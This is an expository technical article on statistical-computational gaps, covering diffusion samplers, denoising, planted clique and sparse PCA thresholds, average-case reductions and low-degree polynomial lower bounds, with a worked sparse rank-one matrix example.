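# Statistical-computational gaps and low-degree hardness as limits on efficient generative sampling

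## Sampling, denoising and efficient computation

A statistical-computational gap exists when data contain enough information to solve a statistical problem, but no known fast algorithm solves it. Such gaps are common in high-dimensional statistics, where the number of unknowns grows with the amount of data. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) lists sparse principal component analysis, community detection in networks and tensor decomposition among the standard cases. More recently, researchers have asked whether the same gaps limit generative models, which produce new images, sounds or molecules resembling a collection of examples. They suspect so because diffusion models, the leading kind for images, generate by removing noise step by step, and removing noise is a statistical estimation problem.

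A generative model is meant to be a sampler, a procedure that turns random bits into outputs that at least approximately follow a chosen probability distribution, called the target distribution and written μ. Each output is a vector with a large number d of coordinates, such as the pixel values of an image. A sampler is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most a fixed power of the problem size, such as d³. Trying all 2^d on-off patterns of d pixels is not efficient in this sense. The standard is crude, since an algorithm that takes d⁵⁰ steps meets it but is too slow to run. It is also asymptotic, meaning that it describes running time as d grows without limit, so it doesn't strictly apply to a single network of fixed size.

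### Three sampling tasks

The word "sampling" covers three jobs, and a proof that one of them is hard need not carry over to the others.

Sometimes the sampler has a full description of μ. In *Sampling, Diffusions, and Stochastic Localization*, Montanari (2023) takes this to mean, in most cases, that one can efficiently compute the ratio of the probabilities of any two points, or the gradient of the log-density. Problems in statistical physics and Bayesian statistics usually take this form, and the traditional tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk whose long-run distribution is μ. But a full description does not guarantee fast sampling. In the Ising model, a model of magnetism, many spins take the values +1 or −1, and each pair has some preference for agreeing or disagreeing. A table of numbers specifies the whole distribution, yet approximate sampling is intractable in general.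 Risteski and Vuong (2026) start from this classical fact in *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models*.

In learning-to-sample, the learner receives only independent samples from an unknown distribution μ and must produce an efficient sampler for it. Training an image generator is a task of this kind. Kearns and colleagues formalised the task in 1994 as "learning a generator", and Moitra and colleagues gave it its present name in 2021. *DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* (Chewi, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from two older ways of learning a distribution by what the learner must output. Parameter estimation outputs the numbers that specify μ, density estimation outputs a function that gives the approximate density at any point, and learning-to-sample outputs a sampler that takes a random seed and returns a fresh draw.

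An example from Kearns and colleagues shows that a distribution can be easy to sample from given its full description, but hard to learn to sample from using only examples. Let f be a pseudorandom function, a deterministic function that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. Let μ produce n random bits followed by the value of f on those bits. Anyone with a circuit for f can sample from μ by drawing n random bits and appending the value of f. A learner with only examples would have to compute f on new inputs, which no efficient learner can do because f is pseudorandom.

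In posterior sampling, we observe a noisy measurement y of a signal x drawn from μ, and the task is to sample from the posterior, the conditional distribution of x given y. For a blurred photograph, this means generating one of the sharp photographs that could have produced it, each with the right probability. If μ and the noise distribution are known, Bayes' rule gives a formula for the posterior, so formally the sampler again has a full description of its target. But each measurement defines a new posterior, and some posteriors may be much harder to sample from than μ itself.

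### The diffusion sampler

Diffusion samplers come in several equivalent notations. The one below is Montanari's, and it is the most convenient for comparing sampling with estimation.

Suppose that somebody has already drawn x from μ and discloses it gradually, through the observation

y_t = t x + W_t.

Here W_t is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose value at time t is Gaussian with variance t in each coordinate. The signal tx grows like t, while the noise grows only like √t. The ratio of their squares is t, so t is also the signal-to-noise ratio. Dividing by t gives y_t/t = x + W_t/t, with an error of about 1/√t in each coordinate, or 0.01 at t = 10,000. As t grows, y_t/t tends to x, a draw from μ.

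As an algorithm this is useless so far, because it begins with the very x that it should produce. A classical theorem on stochastic processes removes the circularity. The random path y_t has exactly the same distribution as the solution of

dy_t = m(y_t, t) dt + dB_t, starting from y_0 = 0,

where B_t is another Brownian motion and

m(y, t) = E[x | t x + √t g = y], with g a vector of independent standard Gaussians.

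The function m is the posterior mean, the average of all possible signals weighted by their probability given the observation y. Over a brief interval dt, the observation moves by x dt + dW_t. The best forecast of this movement from the path alone is m(y_t, t) dt, because the current value y_t contains everything the earlier path reveals about x. The difference between the actual movement and the forecast is unpredictable from the past and fluctuates exactly as much as Brownian motion does. A continuous process with those two properties is a Brownian motion. The theorem's equation therefore describes the same random path without using x, and a computer can simulate it from scratch.

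The smallest example has a single coordinate, with x equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Bayes' rule then gives m(y, t) = tanh(y), an S-shaped curve from −1 to +1. At y = 0 the drift is zero and only the noise moves the process. Once the noise has moved it to y = 3, the drift is about 0.995, so the process tends to keep climbing at nearly unit speed and y_t/t settles at +1. By symmetry, y_t/t settles at −1 in half of all runs. Near the start, m is close to 0, a value x never takes, because m is the posterior mean of x and not a sample from the posterior.

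In practice a computer takes small steps of length Δ. At each step it updates y by adding m̂(y, t)Δ, where m̂ approximates m, and fresh Gaussian noise of variance Δ per coordinate. At some large time T it outputs y_T/T or m̂(y_T, T). Most accounts of diffusion models instead describe adding noise to the data until only noise is left, then running that process backwards. Montanari shows that the two constructions are the same after a change of variables.

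### Training a denoiser

Everything now depends on m. For most distributions of interest nobody can write it down in a usable form, so a neural network has to stand in for it. What makes training possible is that m is the best denoiser in the sense of mean squared error. For any function φ,

E‖φ(y_t) − x‖² = E‖m(y_t, t) − x‖² + E‖φ(y_t) − m(y_t, t)‖².

The first term on the right does not depend on φ, and the second is zero only when φ agrees with m, so minimising the left-hand side over φ gives m. This requires only training examples x_1, …, x_N from μ. One adds noise to them to form y_i = t x_i + √t g_i, then trains the network φ to minimise the average of ‖φ(y_i) − x_i‖².

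This procedure is score matching. The score is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data y_t. By Tweedie's formula it equals m(y, t) − y/t, so the denoiser and the score can each be computed from the other. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) therefore treats training a denoiser and learning a score as one problem.

A trained network can fall short of m because its training set was finite, an error that more data can reduce. Montanari and Vu (2026), in *Computational bottlenecks for denoising diffusions*, stress that m may also not be computable in polynomial time. The network must run in polynomial time because the sampler calls it at every step. Neither unlimited data nor complete knowledge of μ would remove this obstacle.

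In the autumn of 2022, two groups independently settled much of the question of how accurate the denoiser has to be, in papers that appeared at conferences in 2023. Earlier analyses had needed an exponential number of steps, a score estimate accurate at every point, or assumptions that in effect excluded distributions with several separate peaks. Accuracy at every point is hard to guarantee, because score matching controls only the average squared error and improbable regions contain very little training data. Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling is as easy as learning the score*, showed that average accuracy is enough. Suppose that the scores change at a rate of at most L from point to point, that μ satisfies mild moment and entropy conditions, and that the root-mean-square error of the estimated score is of order ε at every noise level. Then a number of steps of order L²d/ε²,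 up to logarithmic factors, brings the output within ε of μ in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Lee, Lu and Tan (2022), in *Convergence of score-based generative modeling for general data distributions*, proved polynomial guarantees for every distribution with bounded support, with closeness measured partly by how far probability mass would have to move.

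Benton and colleagues have since reduced the number of steps to nearly linear in d without any smoothness assumption, and in 2026 Jain and Zhang improved its dependence on the accuracy. These results still require an accurate score estimate. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that one can be obtained, and Chen and colleagues concede that learning the score is difficult in general. They also point out that, by their theorem, if a family of distributions is known to be hard to learn, its scores must be hard to estimate. The theorems reduce sampling to denoising but leave open whether an efficient denoiser exists.

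### Detection, recovery and the two thresholds

That is a question about estimation, and statisticians have studied it for two decades in planted models, where a structured signal x is hidden in random noise. The observation y_t = t x + W_t at a fixed t is one example. Such models pose two problems, detection and recovery. Detection means deciding whether the data contain a signal or are pure noise. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) distinguishes strong from weak detection by the sum of the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss. Strong detection requires this sum to tend to zero as the problem grows, while weak detection only requires it to stay below 1, the value for a coin toss, by a fixed margin. Recovery means estimating x itself, and the baseline is the error of the constant guess E[x], which ignores the data.

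Detecting a hidden structure can be easier than recovering it. If a random network contains a patch with unusually many links, we may be able to tell from the total number of links that the patch exists, but not where it is.

Recovery is possible with unlimited computation when the signal strength is above the information-theoretic threshold, t_Bayes. Known polynomial-time methods succeed above the algorithmic threshold, t_alg, and specialists believe that no polynomial-time method succeeds below it. If t_Bayes is less than t_alg, the problem has a statistical-computational gap, and the signal strengths between the two thresholds form the hard range.

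Wein's opening example is the planted clique. Each pair of n vertices is joined with probability 1/2, then k vertices are chosen at random and all joined to one another. An exhaustive search finds the clique once k exceeds about 2 log₂ n, but it takes n^O(log n) steps, which is more than polynomial. The known polynomial-time algorithms need k to be of order √n. For a million vertices, the two thresholds are about 40 and 1,000. Decades of work have improved the √n threshold by at most a constant factor.

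In the denoising problem the gap takes the form of an inequality. Following Montanari and Vu, a gap exists at signal strength t if there is a constant gap(t) > 0 such that every polynomial-time denoiser m̂ satisfies, once d is large enough,

E‖m̂(y_t) − x‖² ≥ inf_φ E‖φ(y_t) − x‖² + gap(t).

The infimum is over all functions φ, however slow to compute, and the posterior mean m attains it. The error of an efficient denoiser therefore stays above this infimum by a fixed amount as the dimension grows.

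Nobody has proved such an inequality for these problems. A proof would settle the P versus NP question, as Wein notes. Current methods cannot even derive the inequality from the assumption that P and NP differ, because NP-hardness concerns the worst possible input, while an algorithm for a planted model need only succeed on most random inputs. Specialists rely instead on a good deal of circumstantial evidence. Some results show that a fast algorithm for one planted problem would yield a fast algorithm for another, for which every attempt to find one has failed. Others prove that whole classes of algorithms fail in the hard range. In this field, "hard" nearly always means hard assuming a conjecture supported by evidence of this kind.

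Efficient methods work when the signal strength is above the algorithmic threshold. Below t_Bayes, the signal is too weak for any method, and the hard range lies between the two thresholds. Some papers measure noise instead of signal, which reverses the order and often causes confusion. For example, *Sampling with flows, diffusion and autoregressive neural networks* (Ghio, Dandi and colleagues, 2023) uses Δ for the noise level and places the hard range at Δ_alg < Δ < Δ_IT, where Δ_IT is the information-theoretic threshold. Efficient recovery then requires Δ < Δ_alg.

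A diffusion sampler runs from t = 0 to some large t, passing through every signal strength in between. If μ has a hard range, the sampler has to cross it with a denoiser that is wrong by a fixed amount. But sampling only requires producing a new draw from μ, which can be far easier than recovering a hidden one. For a sparse rank-one matrix, a few lines of code produce a perfect sample, while efficient denoising appears to be impossible over a wide range of t. This raises the question of when a gap in estimation limits a sampler.

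## Planted sparse and spiked models and their two thresholds

Answering this requires target distributions with explicit formulas for both thresholds. A few planted models have them, and one of these models, a sparse rank-one matrix, is simple enough to work through by hand.

### The models and their signal strengths

In the planted clique model from Wein's survey, a random graph contains k fully connected vertices, and k is the signal strength. Three other models hide a vector in Gaussian noise.

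The spiked Wigner model is a symmetric n × n matrix Y = λuuᵀ + W, where λ is the signal strength, u is a hidden unit vector, and W is symmetric Gaussian noise with variance 1 off the diagonal and 2 on it. The matrix uuᵀ, called the "spike", has entries u_i u_j.

In the spiked Wishart model, also called the spiked covariance model, the data are N independent samples from an n-dimensional Gaussian distribution with covariance I + θuuᵀ. θ measures how much more the samples vary along u than in other directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to look for u. In sparse PCA, only k of the n entries of u are nonzero, as when a few genes out of thousands vary together.

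Tensor PCA replaces the matrix with a q-index array. The array's entry at position (i₁, …, i_q) is δx_{i₁}⋯x_{i_q} plus Gaussian noise, where δ is the signal strength and x is a hidden vector of n entries, each +1 or −1.

*Computational Equivalence of Spiked Covariance and Spiked Wigner Models via Gram-Schmidt Perturbation* (Bresler and Harbuzova, 2025) tabulates the thresholds of the two matrix models, and *Average-Case Reductions for k-XOR and Tensor PCA* (Bresler and Harbuzova, 2026) gives those of tensor PCA. The table below omits constants and logarithmic factors and assumes N ≥ n for sparse PCA.

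| Model | Signal strength | Information-theoretic threshold | Algorithmic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted clique | k | log n | √n |
| Sparse spiked Wigner | λ | √k | min(k, √n) |
| Sparse PCA | θ | √(k/N) | min(k/√N, √(n/N)) |
| Tensor PCA | δ | n^(−(q−1)/2) | n^(−q/4) |

The minimum in the second row comes from two simple methods. A spectral method computes the top eigenvector of Y and needs λ of order √n, however sparse u is. A thresholding method searches for large individual entries and needs λ of order k, so it works at smaller λ than the spectral method when k is below √n.

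When q = 2, the tensor is an ordinary matrix and the two thresholds of tensor PCA coincide, so a spike with no zero entries has no gap at this level of precision. When q = 3 and n = 10,000, the statistical threshold is 0.0001 and the computational threshold is 0.001. A gap appears when the signal has extra structure, such as sparsity or a third index, that exhaustive search can exploit fully but the known fast algorithms cannot.

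### A sparse rank-one matrix, worked through

Montanari and Vu use the following example to prove their results on the failure of diffusion samplers. The vector u has n entries, of which k, at random positions, are nonzero. Each nonzero entry is independently +1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. The signal is the matrix x = uuᵀ, which has k² nonzero entries of size 1/k, so its squared entries sum to 1. The observation is again y_t = t x + W_t, now with n² entries. The constant guess E[x] is almost the zero matrix, so its squared error is almost 1.

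A heuristic calculation gives the information-theoretic threshold. Suppose that an exhaustive search scores every candidate matrix x′ by multiplying it entry by entry with y_t and adding up the products. The true x scores about t. A candidate that has little in common with x scores only noise, a Gaussian number of variance t. There are about exp(k log(n/k)) candidates when k is much smaller than n, and the largest of M independent Gaussians of variance t is about √(2t log M). The best wrong candidate therefore scores about √(2tk log(n/k)), and the true one beats it when

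t > t_Bayes = 2k log(n/k).

Montanari and Vu confirm this value by adapting a 2015 theorem of Butucea and colleagues. The error of the posterior mean tends to 1 when t is below the threshold t_Bayes by any fixed percentage, and to 0 when t is above it by any fixed percentage.

The algorithmic threshold depends on how sparse u is. In the moderately sparse case, √n ≪ k ≪ n (where "≪" means that the ratio tends to zero), the best known approach is spectral. Because x is symmetric, averaging y_t with its transpose cancels only noise and loses no information about x. The average is t uuᵀ plus symmetric noise, whose off-diagonal entries have variance t/2 because each is the mean of two independent Gaussians of variance t.

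The eigenvalues of a symmetric noise matrix with entries of variance σ² fill the interval from −2σ√n to 2σ√n. A spike of strength t leaves the top eigenvalue where it was until t exceeds σ√n. Above that point one eigenvalue separates from the rest, and its eigenvector starts to point partly towards u. This is the BBP transition, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. With σ² = t/2 the condition becomes

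t > √(nt/2), or equivalently t > n/2.

So t_alg = n/2. Without the averaging step the noise variance would be t and the threshold would be n.

Just above the transition, the eigenvector is still a poor estimate of u. Their squared correlation is 1 − n/(2t), which is 1/6 at t = 0.6n. But the nonzero entries of u have size 1/√k, much larger than the noise in the eigenvector, which is at most about 1/√n per entry. Keeping the eigenvector's k largest entries and rounding them to ±1/√k therefore recovers nearly all of u.

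In the very sparse case, k ≪ √n, looking at single entries works better. The nonzero entries of t x have size t/k and the noise has size √t, so the signal stands out once t exceeds k² by a logarithmic factor. Montanari and Vu give the threshold as t_alg = k² log(n/k²).

| n | k | t_Bayes | t_alg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 92,000 | 500,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | about 1,800 | about 46,000 |
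| 350 | 20 | about 115 | 175 |

The last row uses the size from a neural network experiment by Montanari and Vu. At that size, k is barely larger than √350 ≈ 18.7, so n/2 only roughly indicates where the asymptotic threshold would appear.

In the hard range, the difference between efficient and unlimited computation is about as large as possible. For t below n/2 by any fixed percentage, Montanari and Vu conjecture that every polynomial-time denoiser has error at least 1 − o(1), where o(1) tends to zero. In the first row, at t = 300,000, the posterior mean would reconstruct x almost perfectly, while the best efficient denoiser would do about as well as always returning the zero matrix.

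If all the nonzero entries of u were positive, we could detect the signal by adding up the entries of y_t. The signal would contribute tk to the sum and the noise would have standard deviation n√t, so the test would begin to work around t = n²/k². In the first row that is 10,000, well below the point at which anyone could locate the hidden block. With the random signs in u, the entries of x add up to about 1 on average, so this test is useless. Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel (2019), in *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure*, show that if planted clique is hard, detection and recovery become efficient at the same signal strength for signals without such a bias, up to factors smaller than any power of n.

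### Why NP-hardness does not carry over

An NP-hardness proof transforms instances of one problem into very special instances of another. Brennan and colleagues illustrate this with the classic proof that finding a large independent set, a set of vertices with no edges between them, is hard. The proof converts each clause of a logical formula into a cluster of seven vertices, which represent partial solutions, and adds an edge between any two that conflict. Even if the formula is random, the resulting graph looks nothing like a natural random graph, so the proof doesn't show that planted models are hard.

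Evidence also suggests that the obstacle is fundamental. In 2006 Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that a broad class of reductions probably cannot base average-case hardness on NP-hardness. Maleki and colleagues point out that NP-hardness yields a lower bound for sparse linear regression, but that bound concerns a worst-case choice of the explanatory variables. The sparse matrix example involves no such choice, because both the signal and the noise are random.

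### Reductions from planted clique

Statisticians have instead started from a problem that is already random. An average-case reduction is a polynomial-time procedure that maps pure-noise instances of one problem to pure-noise instances of another, and planted instances to planted ones. The input is not labeled as pure noise or planted, and the output distributions need only be close to the target distributions in total variation distance. If such a reduction maps planted clique to sparse PCA, any efficient test for sparse PCA can be combined with it to detect planted cliques.

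Berthet and Rigollet found the first reduction of this kind for a natural statistical problem, sparse PCA, in 2013. Their lower bound applies only to algorithms that work for every noise distribution in a broad class. In 2015 Ma and Wu gave a reduction for submatrix detection, where a k × k block of a Gaussian matrix has a raised mean. Their bound applies to algorithms that are not given the exact size and mean of the block. In 2017 Gao, Ma and Zhou treated sparse PCA with exactly Gaussian noise, but could prove hardness only for θ up to about k²/N. With a million samples and k = 100, this limit is 0.01. The known algorithms need 0.1, but the result shows no gap in this case because 0.01 is also the information-theoretic threshold.

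Brennan and colleagues' reduction to the symmetric sparse matrix problem covers the example above. It starts from a graph on n vertices that may contain a clique of size K and has three steps.

1. It replaces every pair of vertices with a random number. If the pair has an edge, the number comes from a Gaussian distribution with a small positive mean μ and variance 1. If not, it comes from a second distribution, chosen so that an even mixture of the two is very nearly a standard Gaussian. Pairs inside the clique always have an edge, so their numbers have mean μ. All other pairs have an edge with probability 1/2, so their numbers are pure noise.

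2. It fills in the diagonal, which is empty because no vertex has an edge to itself. The matrix x does have diagonal entries, and they are nonzero exactly at the hidden positions, which the procedure doesn't know. It therefore sets each diagonal entry to a rescaled row sum with extra noise, and this sum tends to be larger for clique vertices. It then weakens the other entries to match and adds fresh noise to keep all entries independent. This multiplies the signal by about K/(2√n).

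3. It spreads the signal over more entries by repeatedly shuffling the matrix, then adding a mirror image of it to a copy in which half the entries have changed sign, and dividing by √2. This operation is a rotation, so independent Gaussian noise remains independent Gaussian noise and the spike keeps its total strength. Each round roughly doubles the number of nonzero entries in the hidden vector.

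The output is a sparse rank-one matrix in standard Gaussian noise, with a spike of strength about μK²/(2√n), which is √t in the notation of y_t. For a clique of size K = n^(1/2−ε), just below the size efficient algorithms can find, t is n^(1−4ε) up to logarithmic factors. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the planted clique conjecture rules out efficient detection whenever t is smaller than n by a factor of some fixed power of n. Brennan and colleagues also show that lower bounds for detection carry over to recovery.

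This argument locates the barrier at n only up to a constant factor, so it leaves open whether the barrier is at n/2 or n/10. The evidence for the constant 1/2 comes from elsewhere, including low-degree polynomial calculations, and Maleki and colleagues list sharp constants of this kind among the open problems. The losses are also large at realistic sizes. For n = 1,000,000 and K = 1,000, μ is about 0.04 and the output has t of about 360, far too weak for any method to recover a vector with thousands of nonzero entries. The hidden vectors don't exactly follow the distribution of u, so the lower bound applies to tests that must succeed on a whole family of similar vectors.

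*Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan and Bresler, 2019) closed the remaining gap between the lower bounds and the known algorithms for a version of sparse PCA in which the sparsity and signal strength may vary slightly. Earlier reductions from planted clique had converted each row of the graph's adjacency matrix into a data sample. This loses signal, because a clique shows up in both rows and columns, while independent samples share structure only across columns. Brennan and Bresler instead convert the graph into the samples' covariance matrix and then generate samples from that.

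They also found that the result survives a much weaker assumption. Even if planted clique is hard only for cliques smaller than n^α, where α may be far below 1/2, the known sparse PCA algorithms are still optimal, up to logarithmic factors, when k is below N^(α/3) and n is large enough. A new algorithm that improved on them even slightly in power at such sparsities would therefore make cliques of size n^α easy to find, not just those a little smaller than √n. This makes the hard range for very sparse signals considerably more credible than it would be if it rested on the exact √n conjecture alone.

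### Planted clique and newer reductions in 2025 and 2026

All of this depends on the planted clique conjecture, which has not been refuted so far. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, cut the time needed to find a clique of size 0.332√n from about n³ to about n^2.37. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for cliques of size λ√n with any fixed λ > 0, though their running time grows as λ falls. As of September 2026, none was known for cliques whose size shrinks relative to √n. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) builds public-key encryption on two assumptions, one about noisy linear equations and the other a version of the conjecture that also rules out some algorithms slightly slower than polynomial time.

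The planted clique conjecture can't rule out all algorithms slower than polynomial time, because exhaustive search finds a clique in n^O(log n) steps. This is one reason to base hardness results on other problems. *Efficient reductions from a Gaussian source with applications to statistical-computational tradeoffs* (2025) derives the hardness of detecting a raised submatrix from the hardness of a rank-one submatrix problem. This result would still hold if someone found a fast clique algorithm, and it can also rule out slower algorithms.

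Bresler and Harbuzova (2026) reduce k-XOR to tensor PCA. In k-XOR, one tries to recover hidden signs from noisy products of k of them, chosen at random. Cryptographers have long assumed that this problem is hard. The reductions combine pairs of the noisy products to produce tensor PCA instances, so the conjectured threshold for k-XOR implies the one for tensor PCA.

Most reductions run in one direction only. Bresler and Harbuzova (2025) gave the first reduction from the sparse spiked Wishart model to the sparse spiked Wigner model. Reductions in the opposite direction already existed, so the two models are now computationally equivalent over a large part of their parameter range. A fast algorithm for either model in its hard range would give a fast algorithm for the other.

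### Lower bounds for classes of algorithms

Lower bounds for statistical-query algorithms are another kind of evidence for hardness. They need no unproven assumption but cover only this class of algorithms. A statistical-query algorithm chooses functions and receives only their averages over the data, not individual data points. An adversary may shift each average by about as much as random sampling would. Such algorithms provably need more than polynomially many queries in the hard ranges of planted clique and sparse PCA.

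For tensor PCA, however, statistical-query lower bounds give the wrong threshold. Maleki and colleagues describe a fourth-order tensor in p dimensions, with signal strength measured by the number of noisy copies available. Statistical-query algorithms need about p³ copies if the tensor is symmetric and p⁴ if it is not, yet an efficient spectral method succeeds with p². A statistical-query lower bound can therefore suggest a computational barrier where none exists, so it is most useful when other methods agree with it.

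Sum-of-squares algorithms are a stronger test. They replace a hard search with a convex optimisation problem over matrices, and a number called the degree controls how closely this problem approximates the original search. At degree D the running time is n^O(D), which is polynomial when D is fixed. The family includes or outperforms many spectral and other standard methods, so if even these algorithms fail, a familiar kind of method that needs less computation is unlikely to succeed. In practice they need a lot of memory. Maleki and colleagues quote an estimate of about a petabyte for degree 6 with only 100 variables.

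They fail in the hard ranges of planted clique, the sparse spiked Wigner model and tensor PCA. For the sparse spiked Wigner model, the 2017 lower bounds of Hopkins and colleagues match the reductions from planted clique, so two very different arguments give the same barrier. As Kunisky and Mao note, the clique result is slightly weaker than the conjecture because it covers cliques only up to n^(1/2−c√(D/log n)) for a constant c, just short of √n. The proofs are long and specific to each model, and the corresponding result for the spiked Wishart model took another five years. The low-degree method grew out of this work and replaces such proofs with a much shorter calculation.

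## Low-degree polynomial tests

The low-degree method considers only algorithms that compute a polynomial in the data. In the planted clique problem, let Y_ij be 1 if vertices i and j are joined and 0 otherwise. The number of edges is the sum of all Y_ij, a polynomial of degree 1. The number of triangles is the sum of all products Y_ij Y_jk Y_ik, which has degree 3. Either count can be used as a test by reporting a clique when it exceeds some cutoff. The degree D limits how many data entries a polynomial can multiply together, and the method uses it to measure the test's complexity.

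In Wein's terms, a polynomial f strongly separates planted data from pure noise if the difference between its averages on the two, divided by the larger of its two standard deviations, grows without limit. By Chebyshev's inequality, a test that compares f to a cutoff halfway between the averages then achieves strong detection, meaning that both error probabilities tend to zero. Weak separation only requires the ratio to stay above some positive constant, and it implies weak detection.

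### The advantage and the likelihood ratio

Write Q for the distribution of pure noise and P for the distribution of planted data. The low-degree advantage is

Adv(D) = max (E_P f − E_Q f) / (standard deviation of f under Q),

where the maximum is over all polynomials f of degree at most D. This ratio ignores the fluctuations of f on planted data, so it can only overstate how well f separates the distributions. If Adv(D) stays bounded as n grows, no polynomial of degree D achieves strong separation. If it tends to zero, none achieves even weak separation.

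The maximum has an exact formula. Let L(y) be the likelihood ratio, the density of y under P divided by its density under Q. Then E_P f = E_Q[L f], so we can write averages over planted data as averages over noise. Adding a constant to f does not change the advantage, so we can assume E_Q f = 0. The numerator is then E_Q[(L − 1) f], the inner product of L − 1 and f, and the denominator is the length of f. The ratio is largest when f points in the direction of L − 1.

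With no limit on the degree, the best f is therefore L − 1 itself. This agrees with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the classical theorem that comparing L with a cutoff is the best possible test. With a limit D, the best f is the orthogonal projection of L − 1 onto the polynomials of degree at most D. Constants are polynomials too, so this projection is L^{≤D} − 1, where L^{≤D} is the projection of L. Hence

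Adv(D) = ‖L^{≤D} − 1‖ = √(‖L^{≤D}‖² − 1).

Wein and some others use "advantage" for ‖L^{≤D}‖ itself, which is always at least 1, so an advantage that tends to 1 in their convention corresponds to one that tends to 0 here.

For Gaussian noise, *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira, 2019) derives a formula for the norm that involves only the signal. The data are Y = X + Z, where X is the signal and the entries of Z are independent standard Gaussians. The Hermite polynomials 1, y, y² − 1 and so on are uncorrelated when y is standard Gaussian, and the one of degree j has mean square j!. If y has mean μ instead of 0, the mean of that polynomial is μ^j.

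Products of Hermite polynomials in different entries form a basis for all polynomials. So ‖L^{≤D}‖² is the sum of the squared averages of these products on planted data, each divided by its mean square under noise. Each average is a moment of the signal, such as E[X₁²X₅]. Its square equals E[X₁²X₅ X′₁²X′₅], where X′ is a second, independent draw of the signal. Adding up all products of the same total degree gives

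‖L^{≤D}‖² = Σ_{d=0}^{D} E[⟨X, X′⟩^d] / d!,

where ⟨X, X′⟩ is the sum of the entrywise products of X and X′. The advantage therefore depends only on how much two independent draws of the signal overlap.

### Degree as a proxy for running time

A polynomial of degree D in n variables has at most about n^D terms. If its coefficients are easy to compute, a computer can evaluate it term by term in time n^{O(D)}, which is polynomial when D is constant. Some high-degree polynomials are also quick to compute, such as the determinant of an n × n matrix, which has degree n. The working hypothesis, which Hopkins stated in his 2018 thesis, is that for natural statistical problems polynomials of degree slightly above log n do at least as well as any polynomial-time algorithm, though this is a conjecture and has exceptions.

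The logarithm comes from spectral methods. Suppose that we build an n × n symmetric matrix M from the data. On pure noise its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, and on planted data there is one more at 1 + ε. The trace of M^{2m} is the sum of the 2m-th powers of the eigenvalues, and it is a polynomial of degree 2m in the entries of M. On noise it is at most n. On planted data it is at least (1 + ε)^{2m}, which exceeds n once

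2m > log n / log(1 + ε).

With n = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, the required degree is about 145. Power iteration, which estimates the top eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by M, also needs a number of steps proportional to log n. The constant of proportionality depends on ε, so "degree log n" can be rather large in practice.

Kunisky and colleagues proved part of this argument for Gaussian and random-sign noise. Their theorem covers spectral methods that use the largest absolute eigenvalue of a polynomial-size matrix whose entries are constant-degree polynomials in the data. Suppose the average of this eigenvalue on planted data exceeds, by a constant factor, a level that pure noise reaches with probability smaller than any inverse power of n. Then the advantage diverges at some degree of order log n. So if the advantage is bounded at a degree that grows faster than log n,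 no spectral method of this kind works.

The general version of the hypothesis matches polynomials of degree D with algorithms that run in time exp(D), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so higher degrees represent slower algorithms. In tensor PCA with a q-index array, Kunisky and colleagues find that the advantage starts to diverge at a signal strength of order n^(−q/4) D^(−(q−2)/4). For q = 3 and n = 10,000, this signal strength is about 0.001 at constant degree and about 0.0003 at D = 100. When D is of order n, it reaches 0.0001, the information-theoretic threshold. The known algorithms have the same tradeoff between running time and signal strength.

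Planted clique shows the same agreement. Polynomials fail in its hard range up to a degree of nearly (log n)². This degree is consistent with exhaustive search, which looks for a clique of about log n vertices and so about (log n)² edges. As of June 2025, however, Wein knew of no proof that polynomials of degree well above log n succeed where these slower algorithms do. The evidence for these algorithms is that lower bounds on the degree correspond to known running times.

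### The sparse rank-one matrix against pure noise

In the sparse example from the previous section, the data are y_t = t uuᵀ + W_t. Dividing by √t makes the noise standard and the signal X = √t uuᵀ. For two independent draws u and u′, ⟨X, X′⟩ = t(u·u′)², and the formula becomes

‖L^{≤D}‖² = Σ_{d=0}^{D} (t^d / d!) E[(u·u′)^{2d}].

The vectors u and u′ share k²/n nonzero positions on average, and each shared position adds +1/k or −1/k to their dot product with equal probability. So u·u′ has mean 0 and variance 1/n. If k is well above √n, the vectors share many positions and u·u′ is nearly Gaussian. For n = 1,000,000 and k = 10,000, they share about 100 positions, and the fourth moment of u·u′ is within 0.4% of the Gaussian value.

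The 2d-th moment of a Gaussian with variance 1/n is (2d)!/(2^d d! n^d). Substituting it gives

‖L^{≤D}‖² ≈ Σ_{d=0}^{D} C(2d, d) (t/2n)^d,

where C(2d, d) is the number of ways to choose d objects from 2d. The ratio of each term to the one before approaches 2t/n as d grows. For t below n/2 the terms eventually shrink geometrically, and the sum tends to 1/√(1 − 2t/n) as D grows. For t at or above n/2 it has no finite limit. The calculation thus gives the spectral threshold t_alg = n/2, including the constant, without referring to eigenvalues.

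| t/n | Limit of the squared norm | Advantage | Advantage at degree 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.12 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 1.41 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 2.24 | 1.11 | 0.63 |
| 0.49 | 7.07 | 2.46 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 or more | infinite | infinite | √(t/n) |

The Gaussian approximation is accurate enough when D is much smaller than k²/n. Wein quotes the corresponding theorem for sparse PCA, which states that below the spectral threshold, no polynomial of degree o(k²/n) achieves strong separation. The best known algorithms there take time of about exp(k²/n), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, as the hypothesis relating degree to running time predicts.

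In the very sparse case, k ≪ √n, two draws usually share no nonzero position. They share exactly one with probability about k²/n, and such pairs contribute about (k²/n)e^{t/k²} to the sum. This contribution stays small until t reaches k² log(n/k²), the value of t_alg given earlier for this case. Pairs that share more positions lower the t at which the sum diverges, but only by logarithmic factors.

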